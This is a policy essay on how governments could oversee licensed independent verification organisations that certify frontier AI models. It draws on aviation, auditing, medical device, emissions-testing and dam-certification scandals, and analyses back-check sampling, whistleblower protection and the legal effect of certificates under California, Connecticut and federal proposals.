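If the Under Secretary revoked an IVO's licence, its clients' models would probably stay on the market, because a developer can release a model without its IVO's approval, whereas Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without a certificate. The clients could face fines of up to $1 million a day until they found another IVO, but a company earning $500 million a month from one model could afford that for a while. The overseer would also lose its main source of information about the models.

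Anthropic proposed a stronger system in June 2026, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as FAA-style testing with government power to block or reverse a release. That power would fill a gap in the July bill, but an overseer also needs to know when to use it. The FAA already had the power to refuse to approve the 737 MAX but didn't know enough about MCAS to see a reason to do so.

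### Why Arthur Andersen's collapse protected the other auditors

An overseer that knows a certifier is bad may still be afraid to remove it. Arthur Andersen was one of five accounting firms that audited most large companies. In March 2002, US prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients left within weeks, before any verdict. The firm was convicted in June and then stopped auditing public companies. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury had received faulty instructions, but that was too late to save the firm.

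The collapse probably frightened auditors, but it also made another collapse more harmful. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2003 that the four remaining firms audited more than 78% of American public companies, and that those companies made 99% of public-company sales. A multinational that used one of the four as its auditor and another as its consultant might have only two left to choose from, and one of those might audit its main competitor.

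In 2005, one of the four, KPMG, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept a monitor instead of putting it on trial. The attorney general explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. The decision was reasonable, but the other large firms could conclude that the government would try hard to keep them in business.

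With two or three IVOs, an AI overseer would be in this position from the start. The July bill requires the licensing rules to specify when corrective action is mandatory as well as when an IVO loses its licence, so the Under Secretary could include an intermediate step, such as replacing the team responsible for a bad report. Each IVO should also have to keep its files in a form that a rival could take over within a few weeks. Otherwise the Under Secretary would have to choose between issuing a warning and causing a crisis by revoking a licence, and would probably choose the warning in many cases.

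### How the European Union regained control of device certifiers

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets*, a summary of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, cites private certifiers of medical devices as a successful example of regulation. Europe's experience is more mixed, but it shows that governments can regain control.

In the EU, private "notified bodies" certify devices such as pacemakers and hip implants. Each country's government approves and supervises the certifiers based there, but a manufacturer can hire a certifier from any member state and sell the device throughout the EU. This gave governments a reason to be lenient, because strict supervision could drive business to certifiers in other countries, while much of the harm from lenient supervision would fall on patients elsewhere.

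After a scandal over faulty breast implants, the EU began sending joint teams in 2013 to inspect notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices. The teams included experts from the European Commission and other member states, so a government could no longer quietly tolerate poor work by its own certifiers. The number of notified bodies fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 five years later. Some lost their approval or gave it up, and others had to stop certifying particular types of device.

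A regulation passed in 2017 went further and made every notified body apply again under stricter rules. It also requires national authorities to back-check a sample of each body's assessments. But approval was slow. The first notified body qualified in January 2019, and only about 20 had qualified when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications for certificates under the new rules and received about 2,000. The EU then postponed the deadlines for existing devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because hospitals might have run short of devices. By 2025, the number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50.

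The fall in numbers shows that regulators were willing to remove some certifiers, which they could do because dozens of others remained. It doesn't prove that the remaining certifiers became more accurate, since small ones may have left because of the cost. The delays came mostly from making every certifier requalify at about the same time. An AI overseer could avoid that by renewing IVOs' licences in different years.

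Joint inspections might transfer better. If officials from Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office helped inspect American IVOs, the Under Secretary would have more trouble hiding a weak one. Developers would object to showing their secrets to more governments, so the foreign officials might be limited to the IVO's methods and a few redacted reports, though even that much access would have been useful in Europe before 2013.

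### Does overseeing a few certifiers take fewer experts?

Hadfield and Clark expect a government to need less expertise to oversee a few private regulators than to regulate every company itself. It would need fewer people, but they would probably need the same kind of expertise as people who regulate the companies directly.

If the IVOs run new tests, they would need roughly 150 assessors for six developers. At the FAA's ratio of staff to delegates, the overseer would have four or five employees, including two or three engineers. They could check that reports arrived on time and that the right person had signed them. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that FAA staff often caught paperwork errors and missed issues that could affect safety.

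A more serious overseer might have two experts in each of five fields, such as biology, cyberattacks, misalignment, the security of model weights and company governance. It would need these ten people even if it licensed only one IVO. If it also repeated a fifth of the IVOs' work, it would need about 30 more. That makes 40 people instead of 150, but all 40 would have to be about as good as the people whose work they checked.

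At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $16 million a year. If six developers each paid an IVO $40 million, as in the earlier example, the overseer would cost about 7% of what the developers spent on assessments. Congress could easily recover this through a levy on the developers, but the July bill doesn't include one.

The government would also need these experts in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce restricted a model and the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show adequate evidence for it. Without technical staff, the Secretary would rely on the IVO to defend its own report against the developer's scientists.

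Khan finds the same weakness in a framework that OpenAI published in June 2026. The framework would require developers to submit models to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. But CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline, so a CAISI with too few staff to meet its deadlines would let models through by default. The July bill has no such deadline, but much the same problem would arise if the overseer took six months to read each six-monthly report.

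OpenAI also proposes that CAISI develop some of its evaluation methods with the companies it evaluates. Khan accepts that this might close the gap in expertise quickly, but points out that an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. Open consultation on binding rules would help, because a rival laboratory or a university might notice that a proposed test favored the company that suggested it.

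### Pressure from above and offers of jobs

Good engineers are little help if their managers can ignore them in private, as FAA managers did over rudder cables and lightning. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, and it gives the Under Secretary no fixed term or protection from dismissal. A Secretary who wanted an American company to release a model before a Chinese company did could appoint someone who agreed.

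Making the Under Secretary fully independent would prevent voters from holding politicians responsible for decisions about how much risk to accept. A better rule would let superiors overrule the technical staff but require them to give written reasons to Congress and GAO. The bill already requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days of an emergency order. An explanation is needed most when the Secretary receives an IVO's warning of imminent catastrophic risk and decides to do nothing, but the bill requires no notice in that case.

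State attorneys general could provide another check if the federal overseer ignored a violation. They could choose to receive IVOs' reports, at least in redacted form, and could sue a developer that failed to hire an IVO or give it access. But they could not sue while a federal case about the same violation was pending. The bill exempts IVOs' reports to the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists would have trouble finding out what the overseer had known.

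People who move between industry and an agency can bring the industry's view into the agency more gradually. Ali Bahrami managed the FAA directorate responsible for large airliners, joined a trade association of aircraft manufacturers in 2013, and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of aviation safety. Such moves are legal and can bring useful knowledge into government, but an official who has spent four years making the industry's case may sincerely find it more convincing.

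The 2020 aviation law stops FAA supervisors from overseeing a company that employed them in the previous year. It also restricts manufacturers from using FAA officials who left within the past two years to represent them before the agency. The July bill has no such rules for the AI overseer's staff. General federal ethics law limits former officials' contact with their old agency, but mostly lets them take a job at a company they oversaw and advise it behind the scenes.

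In AI, a researcher could leave a developer for an IVO, assess her former colleagues, move to the government to oversee the IVO, and then return to the developer. Long bans on such moves would leave the overseer short of staff, as they would the IVOs, so it would be more practical to let people move but keep them away from particular cases. For example, the overseer could bar officials from decisions about a former employer for two years and require them to disclose any job talks as soon as they begin. It should also limit who knows which findings it plans to re-check, since an employee who left for a certifier could take the list along, as happened at the American overseer of auditors.

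### Repeat assessments as a way to keep control

The July bill seems to let the Under Secretary assign a repeat assessment to a different IVO from the one that made the first findings. The developer would have to give the second IVO access too.

Repeating even a few of an IVO's tests could help deter false findings. Suppose its report contains 40 findings that another team can retest, such as whether a known attack still defeats a safeguard, and four of them are false. If the overseer retests five at random, it has a 43% chance of picking at least one false finding, and if it retests ten, the chance is 70%. Both figures are above the 10% to 30% chance of detection that was enough to make honesty the better choice in the earlier examples, though the overseer would still have to treat a false finding as serious.

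The overseer has to choose what to repeat at random, because if it orders repeats only when it is suspicious, it relies on the reports themselves to reveal a problem. The repeats also need to come early. In 2017, the unions representing FAA engineers objected to a plan to shift effort from checks during certification to audits afterwards. They warned that later audits would probably miss unsafe features and that, by then, large numbers of the aircraft would be carrying passengers. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than an airline can refit a fleet, but it cannot recall model weights once it has published them.

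Government staff should do some of the repeats themselves, even if a second IVO could do them more cheaply. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX thought some FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's work because they had not been involved enough in it. An official who tries to break a model's safeguards a few times a year is more likely to notice when an IVO's report leaves out an obvious attack.

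## How does outright corruption arise, and how is it found?

An IVO's report might leave out an obvious attack because the assessors didn't think of it, or because someone paid them to omit it. The overseer receives the same report either way. Bias may leave no trace, but people who lie on purpose often have to copy data, move money or discuss the lie with each other, which leaves evidence for an investigator to find.

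### Borrowed exhaust in Mexico City

Mexico City introduced twice-yearly emissions tests for cars in 1990. By 2003 it had 80 licensed test centres, nearly all of them private, and the rules looked strict. A computer read the exhaust directly, so technicians couldn't type in a false result. Every centre needed surveillance cameras, and officials inspected the equipment without warning. In 2001, the World Bank note *Emission Control* concluded that the programme now worked well, after earlier trouble with evasion.

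A year later, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly chosen centres. Six passed it for a "tip" of $5 to $40. According to Oliva's 2012 working paper on the tests, technicians usually did this by entering the dirty car's details into the computer and then measuring the exhaust of a clean one, known as a donor car.

The donor was normally another customer's car that had just passed, so the same car supplied two or more readings in a row. Repeated tests of one car give different readings, but they differ much less than readings from two different cars. Oliva looked for centres where each reading was closer to the previous one in the same lane than the cars' age, make, engine size and mileage could explain. Similar cars might also arrive together, such as those from one company's fleet, so Oliva also controlled for readings taken in neighbouring lanes at about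 the same time.

Of the 80 centres, 63 showed signs of using donor cars. If every centre had been honest, the statistical test would have flagged only about four by chance. Results were also most alike when emissions tests were less than five minutes apart, as one would expect if nobody had to disconnect one car and connect another.

Most drivers didn't cheat, even though most centres let them. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2015, published version) estimates that 9.6% of owners of older cars paid a bribe of about $20. This is probably a little low, because the supposedly honest centres used for comparison may have taken some bribes too. An official who watched a few tests at a corrupt centre could easily have seen nothing wrong.

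The prices help to explain who paid bribes. A test cost $16, and every second test was free. The owner of a dirty car with a 30% chance of passing each test would need 3.3 visits on average and pay about $31 in fees. A bribe would bring the total to $36 but guarantee a pass on the first visit, so it would be worth paying for anyone willing to spend more than about $2 to avoid an extra trip. The owner of a car with a 90% chance of passing would have almost no reason to pay a bribe, so bribes mostly let through the cars that the tests were supposed to catch.

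Oliva estimates that ending the cheating and charging more for retests would together have cut emissions by 3,708 tons, at a high cost to car owners. The figure doesn't show how much ending the cheating would have achieved alone. Corruption was still a problem in June 2016, when the Mexican government announced new rules against it at the test centres after the area's first air quality alert in 13 years (*Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution*, 2016).

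An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by giving its certifier a safer version of the model than the one customers use. Strict controls on the tests wouldn't reveal the swap, just as Mexico City's computers didn't reveal donor cars. To detect it, the certifier would need to record a digital fingerprint of the model weights it tested, and somebody would have to compare that with the fingerprint of the weights on the developer's servers.

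### The stability declaration at Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil. The mine's offices and canteen stood directly below it. The official death toll is 270, but relatives usually say 272 because two of the victims were pregnant. The mining company Vale operated the dam. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable.

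ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026) sets out the case against TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam. This is one side's account, since ECCHR is a human rights organisation that supports a criminal complaint by victims' relatives. It reports that several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of safety defects. Internal e-mails suggest that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian staff feared losing Vale's other business if they also refused. According to the criminal investigation, the staff then lowered the standard they were using so that the dam would reach the required safety factor, which is the ratio of a dam's strength to the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing.

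The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the change a little differently, as a switch to new and faulty calculation methods. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to change a method. If TÜV SÜD's engineers believed the new calculation was better, they may have been careless or biased but weren't corrupt, whereas signing when they knew the dam was unsafe would be corrupt even if nobody offered them a bribe. A Munich court is now examining part of this question. When its hearings resumed on 2 December 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Tödliche Umweltkatastrophe* (2026) asked what a TÜV SÜD engineer had known about the dam.

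| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD's subsidiary declared the dam stable four months before it collapsed | Established |
| Its staff feared losing Vale's business | Alleged, on the basis of internal e-mails |
| Its staff changed the standard or method to get a pass | Alleged by criminal investigators |
| Vale and the subsidiary knew the dam was unstable | Alleged; on trial in Brazil |
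| An employee of the German parent company was involved | Alleged; on trial in Brazil and under investigation in Germany |
| The German parent company owes damages | Disputed in the Munich civil case |

Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people and two companies in February 2020, but a dispute over which court should hear the case delayed it for years. Hearings began in February 2026 and are currently scheduled to run until May 2027. In June, Estado de Minas' *Ex-presidente da Vale volta a ser réu em ações pelo desastre* (2026) reported that Vale's former president was again a defendant, accused of aggravated homicide and environmental crimes.

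Munich prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide, and have not decided whether to bring charges. They said in May that they expected to finish by early 2027, and the time limit for prosecution expires in January 2029. In the civil case, about 1,500 people are seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD. The court was still waiting for technical reports in late November, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). According to Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*, TÜV SÜD's lawyers denied liability in 2021, and one told the court that the operator of a dam "is responsible for its stability".

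Whatever the courts decide, the earlier refusals were a warning. A regulator has much less reason to trust one engineer's signature if it knows that several others looked at the same dam and wouldn't sign. An IVO that turns down a developer, or stops work before finishing a report, should have to tell the Under Secretary why. Reporting this would take little work and would provide evidence before a disaster happens.

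### Stolen inspection lists at the audit regulator

Corruption can also start inside the overseer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the nonprofit regulator that Congress created after Enron to oversee auditors. It inspects a sample of each large firm's audits and keeps confidential which ones it plans to inspect, so that the firm can't prepare those files in advance.

KPMG obtained the plans from people who had moved, or hoped to move, from the PCAOB to the firm. Brian Sweet left the PCAOB for KPMG in 2015 and took confidential inspection information with him. Cynthia Holder followed, and Jeffrey Wada, an inspections leader still at the PCAOB, passed on more while trying to get a job at KPMG. Such moves are often legal, but here confidential information was part of what the newcomers had to offer. Prosecutors called it a "chain of corruption", according to Compliance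 Week.

KPMG said it heard about the leak from an internal source in early 2017, and it then told the regulators. Back-checks had not uncovered the leak. The PCAOB later revised its 2014 and 2015 inspection reports on KPMG to criticise the firm's slow response to earlier quality problems.

In March 2019, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, KPMG's national head of audit quality. According to Investment Executive, Middendorf was convicted on three counts of wire fraud and Wada on two, and each was convicted on one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Several others pleaded guilty, including Holder, who served eight months in prison. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered staff cheating on internal training exams.

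Courts later threw out the individuals' convictions. In a different case, a federal appeals court had ruled that advance information about an agency's planned regulation was not government property. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, prosecutors then conceded they couldn't prove that the PCAOB's inspection plans were property either, which the wire fraud charges required. Those charges were the only ones on which Middendorf and Wada stood convicted, because the jury had acquitted them of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The appeals court sent their cases back for dismissal in December 2023. A judge vacated the convictions of Sweet and another former partner, Thomas Whittle, in February 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *Two More Ex-KPMG Partners' Convictions Tossed in Cheating Plot* (2024) reported. Holder's followed in March, long after the prison sentence.

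These rulings show that a government can catch people stealing its inspection plans and still lack a suitable law to punish them. None of the rulings found that the leak hadn't happened. Congress could avoid the argument about property by making it a specific offence to take or use an AI overseer's confidential plans.

Back-checks can be worse than none if the list of reports to be checked is stolen. Suppose the overseer plans to re-check two of ten reports, and an IVO learns which two. The IVO can do honest work on those and falsify the other eight, and the overseer's records will show that every finding it checked was accurate.

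The best protection is for the overseer to draw the reports at random after the IVOs have submitted them, so that there is no list to steal beforehand. Each IVO should also submit its raw test logs with the report, so that it can't edit them after learning of the draw. The July text before the U.S. House requires the licensing rules to provide a secure way to submit reports and other sensitive information, which could include the logs.

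### What patterns in the data can reveal

Statistics can expose some false reports without anyone repeating the tests. Invented readings often bunch just inside the legal limit, as they did in the Gujarat pollution audits. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, describe similar bunching in Chilean car inspections, where many readings fall just below the limit or suspiciously close to zero.

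Comparing certifiers with each other is less reliable. Barahona and colleagues studied more than 15 million Chilean vehicle inspections and found that when a new competitor entered a market, the chance of passing at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test rose from about 90% to about 95%, so stations rejected half as many polluting cars. The effect was largest where one firm had been the only one in the market.

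In Santiago, which already had many competing stations, an extra one made almost no difference. But the bunched readings pointed to misconduct there too, so the small effect doesn't show that competition was harmless or that the stations were honest. If most stations are already passing too many cars, no single station stands out. This may also explain the small effect of competition in New York, where the market was crowded before the study began.

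An AI overseer would have the same difficulty if all its IVOs were equally lenient, and it would have far less data. Mexico City's centres tested about 20,000 cars each in 2003, while an IVO with two clients might write four regular reports a year, too few for a statistical test to find a pattern in the verdicts. But each report could rest on thousands of recorded attacks on a model, and a computer could search those for results copied from an earlier assessment. Finding copies would be strong evidence of fraud, but finding none would prove much less, because an IVO can also run every test honestly and then lie about what the results mean.

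Undercover visits would be hard to repeat with AI certifiers. The Mexican reporters succeeded because they looked like ordinary customers, but there are only six frontier developers, so an official can't plausibly pose as another one.

### Why checking one report in ten is too few

Suppose each report has an independent chance q of a back-check, k of the reports are false, and a back-check always exposes a false report. The chance of catching at least one is then:

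1 − (1 − q)^k

If a region has 3,000 factories with one report each, and 1% of the reports are false, there are 30 false reports to find. Five AI developers with two regular reports each per year produce only ten reports, of which perhaps one is false.

| Share of reports checked | 1 false report | 2 false reports | 5 false reports | 30 false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 96% |
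| 20% | 20% | 36% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the overseer checks 10% of the reports on thousands of factories, it will almost certainly discover a widespread problem and can then investigate further. But it will miss a single false report about an AI model nine times in ten. Such sampling therefore doesn't suit a handful of developers, especially when one false report could conceal the risk of a catastrophe.

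A 10% chance of detection is also a weak deterrent. In the earlier example with fixed costs, that chance had to exceed 22.5% for honesty to be more profitable for an IVO with three clients, and 30% for one with two. A bribe would raise both figures. Back-checks will also miss some false reports. If they catch 60% of them, checking one report in ten gives a 6% chance of detection, and the overseer would have to check half of all reports to reach 30%.

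So the overseer should probably check every report, but it needn't repeat all the work. Suppose each of the ten reports contains 40 findings that take equal effort to retest, and the overseer can do 100 retests a year. If it repeated two and a half reports in full, it would have about a 25% chance of reaching any particular false report. If it used the same 100 retests to check ten random findings in every report, it would have a 70% chance of exposing a report with four false findings, as in the earlier example.

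If only one finding is false, both approaches have a 25% chance of catching it. The overseer should therefore always retest the few findings that would matter most if wrong, such as whether the safeguards stop the model from helping with biological weapons, and choose the other findings to retest at random.

Some retests will disagree with the original result even if nobody lied. Oliva cites a study from Phoenix in which 8% of the cars that passed on their first attempt would have failed an immediate retest. If AI tests were equally variable, 100 retests a year of favourable findings would produce about eight disagreements even if every IVO were honest, so it would be unfair to revoke a licence over a single disagreement. The direction of the errors is more informative, because honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is, while an IVO lying for a client will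 nearly always report results that favour the client. With only a few disagreements a year, though, the overseer would usually have to read the logs and interview the testers to find out what happened.

### Giving insiders a way to report

An insider can reveal things that a back-check can't, such as an instruction to remove a paragraph. Suppose five people at an IVO know that a finding is false, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is then 41%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 30%, it would be 83%. Real colleagues aren't independent, since they have the same boss and may each wait for someone else to speak. Four of Boeing's delegates knew of the simulator result, but they apparently kept quiet about it. Still, protecting insiders would cost much less than repeating every test.

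Americans for Responsible Innovation rightly objected that the July 2026 FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Under Secretary could fix this by publishing a secure address for reports and assigning someone to read them. Giving dismissed whistleblowers the right to sue their employers would be harder, because regulations alone probably couldn't do it and Congress would have to change the law.

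Whistleblower protection should cover the staff of developers, IVOs, yearly auditors and their subcontractors. Contractors may know most about a false finding but have the least job security. California's SB 53 gives special protections to developers' employees who work on serious safety risks, but not to an outside certifier's staff. The EU's broader whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act and can protect people who work for contractors and suppliers.

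An IVO's staff will also have signed strict confidentiality agreements, for good reasons. Congress should make clear that these agreements can't stop an employee from reporting to the overseer. The agreements could still stop the employee from giving the same documents to a newspaper or a rival developer, which would make the exception easier for developers to accept. If the overseer ignored the report, though, the employee would need somewhere else to take it, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general.

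Even a good law against retaliation would protect only a job that someone already has. The evaluator in the earlier example earns $300,000 and has a 30% chance of a $1 million job at the developer. If reporting a false finding ended that chance, it would cost her $210,000 a year in expected pay. She couldn't sue, because she would never know why the offer didn't come. In a field with so few employers, keeping her name secret may matter more than a right to get her old job back. But if only three people knew about the false finding, her employer could probably guess who reported it.

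A reward could make up for some of that loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The FRONTIER Act's fines on developers could fund similar rewards, and 10% of a $30 million fine would give an informant $3 million. The bill sets no fines for IVOs, however, so an employee who exposed a false IVO report might help end the employer's licence and receive no reward. Rewards also attract weak or malicious claims, including from a rival's employees. The overseer should treat a tip as a reason to run a back-check, and should pay only if the evidence confirms the claim.

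## What is a certificate worth in court, and who answers for a wrong one?

Suppose a criminal uses a certified AI model to plan an attack on a city's water supply, and hundreds of people fall ill. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the developer for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. The developer shows the court its certificate, which could end the case, make it harder for the victims to win, or have almost no effect, depending on the law. If the certificate was wrong, the victims may also want to sue the certifier.

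### Five legal effects of a certificate

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a certified developer from some or all liability. Proposals for AI range from nearly complete protection to none.

| Legal effect | What happens to the victims' case | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The court dismisses it, even if the developer was careless | Ball's proposal, for harm from other people's misuse |
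| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves that it had a certificate | SB 813, March 2025 |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes that the developer was careful unless the victims produce evidence against this | SB 813, May 2025 |
| Admissible evidence | The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much it matters | SB 813 as signed; Connecticut's pilot, in some private lawsuits |
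| No effect | The certificate gives the developer no special protection | SB 813, January and June 2026; Connecticut's pilot, in lawsuits by the state |

An affirmative defence is a fact that defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. The March 2025 version of SB 813 made it "an affirmative defense to liability" that a designated private body had certified the model at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The defence protected companies that used a certified model as well as the developer. Because a certificate is easy to prove, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) treats this defence as a form of immunity.

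The May 2025 version was much weaker. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a certificate created a "rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care", which victims could overcome with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. But victims in a negligence case already have to prove that the developer was careless, so they would need such evidence anyway. The presumption also wouldn't obviously help a developer against a claim that its product was defective, since some of those claims succeed even when the developer was careful.

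By January 2026, the bill no longer included the protection. The bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists none, and the June version had none either. The July amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) added a milder clause. In the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

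This clause makes the fact of an audit relevant but doesn't mention the result, and it doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO. Victims can use the clause too. If an auditor warned a developer about the weakness that later caused the harm, the audit could be the best evidence against the developer. A cautious company lawyer might therefore see a voluntary audit as a risk.

Connecticut's rule is more precise. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot with at most five IVOs, running from July 2027 to June 2030. A developer can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the harm is within the scope the state approved for that certificate. If the state approved an IVO to check for cyberattacks, its certificate wouldn't help the developer in a case about a toxin. A developer also can't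 use a certificate to defend itself against the state's attorney general or agencies.

A developer is supposed to lose this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The last condition gives an IVO's corrections some force, which they mostly lack in the FRONTIER Act. But the exceptions are awkwardly drafted. They remove the whole rule about evidence, including its limits, so read literally, they might return a reckless developer to the ordinary rules, which could allow the certificate as evidence. A judge may also have to decide whether the developer was reckless before the jury has heard the case.

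Ball proposes a "safe harbor from all tort liability related to misuse by others." Under it, the victims of the attack on the water supply could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also suggests weaker versions. One would give full protection only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Another would replace the safe harbor with a presumption of reasonable care, but apply that presumption to every tort claim. Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to join.

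### Why the most lenient certificate can be the best buy

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and protection from lawsuits is a strong one. But a developer that wants a certificate only for its legal effect has no reason to pay for a strict one if a lenient one works just as well in court.

The law firm Pillsbury called certification under the first version of SB 813 a potential "strategic asset" and advised companies to consider it when planning their legal defence and insurance. A company that followed this sensible advice would compare certificates by how much protection they gave and by price.

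Suppose a developer can spend $100 million a year on thorough safety work and face expected damages of $60 million, or spend $10 million on minimal work and face expected damages of $200 million. Two certifiers each charge $20 million for a certificate. The strict one requires thorough work, and the lenient one accepts minimal work. If a certificate counts only as evidence, assume that one from the strict certifier cuts expected damages by a quarter, and one from the lenient certifier cuts them by only 5%, because the victims' lawyers can show the jury how little the lenient certifier did.

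| Legal effect of the certificate | Thorough work, no certificate | Thorough work, strict certificate | Minimal work, lenient certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160 million | $180 million | $230 million |
| Admissible evidence | $160 million | $165 million | $220 million |
| Immunity | $160 million | $120 million | $30 million |

If a certificate gives immunity, the developer buys the lenient one and does minimal work. If damages reflect the harm, the expected harm rises from $60 million to $200 million a year, and the victims bear all of it. If the certificate is only evidence, the developer does thorough work but doesn't buy a certificate, saving $5 million.

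California and Connecticut have chosen the weaker legal effect, so their schemes will probably also need customers to reward certified developers. In the example, a strict certificate is worthwhile if it brings in more than $5 million of extra profit from hospitals or banks that trust it. It's unclear whether customers will care that much. If they don't, few developers will use the schemes, but that is better than having schemes that protect careless developers.

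### The argument over immunity in California

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that a certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new dangers or to do more than the certificate required. Companies that used the model could even be safer not looking, because evidence that they knew of a danger might make the harm seem intentional. The committee imagined a company that puts a certified self-driving system in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable.

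A coalition of advocacy groups gave a more dramatic example, in which an armed AI drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability if it had a certificate on the day of the crash, even if the attorney general had already begun removing the certifier's designation. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. A generous safe harbour would have made its certificates more valuable.

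Senator McNerney replied that independent experts could adapt safety standards to a changing technology without imposing excessive bureaucracy on developers. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that the bill would give companies a reason to find and reduce foreseeable risks. The bill's text suggests a better reply, because it required certifiers to check for "heightened care", which is more than the reasonable care that negligence law demands. A certified developer should therefore have been safer than the law required. This argument works if the certifier does its job, but the developer would have kept its protection even if the certifier didn't.

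Ball adds that lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half of what defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US programme for people injured by vaccines. But that programme gives victims a fund to claim from, and Ball's proposal includes no such fund. Victims would have to sue whoever misused the model, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

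The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, raised an objection that is hard to answer. Courts can already consider whether a developer followed a good private standard, so the developer can use it to show that it took care. There's no obvious reason why victims should lose because a developer followed a poor one.

McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defence with the presumption. In January 2026, after the presumption had also been removed, the trade group TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The complaint seems to support the idea that developers need a legal reward, although TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had also opposed the version that offered near-total immunity. Individual developers might still have joined the scheme under that version.

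### The certifier's immunity in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act makes very large developers hire an IVO, so it doesn't need to reward them for joining. Section 5(q) of the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives instead protects the IVO. An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model is immune from all claims for the loss if a catastrophic risk from that model materializes. This seems to cover claims by the developer too, so a developer that had to pay victims $1 billion couldn't recover any of it from the IVO that missed the danger.

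The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the victim has to show three things about the IVO:

- It acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
- It knew that it had no legal or factual justification.
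- It disregarded a known or obvious risk that made the harm very likely to outweigh the benefit.

The victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the IVO's wrongdoing was deliberate, not just careless or reckless, and that it caused the injury. This is a higher standard than the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases. The victim can't demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. Freedom-of-information requests don't give the victim the full assessment either, so the victim may have to accuse the IVO of deliberate wrongdoing on the basis of a redacted report.

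Even a corrupt IVO could escape some claims. Suppose it took a bribe to hide a weakness, and a cyberattack then destroyed $5 billion of property without seriously injuring anyone. Prosecutors could still charge the people involved, but the owners of the property couldn't sue the IVO.

The immunity also depends oddly on the size of the disaster, because it covers only catastrophic risks, and the bill's threshold is more than 50 casualties. If a model killed 40 people and did little other harm, a careless IVO might still be liable under state law, but it would be immune if the model killed 60.

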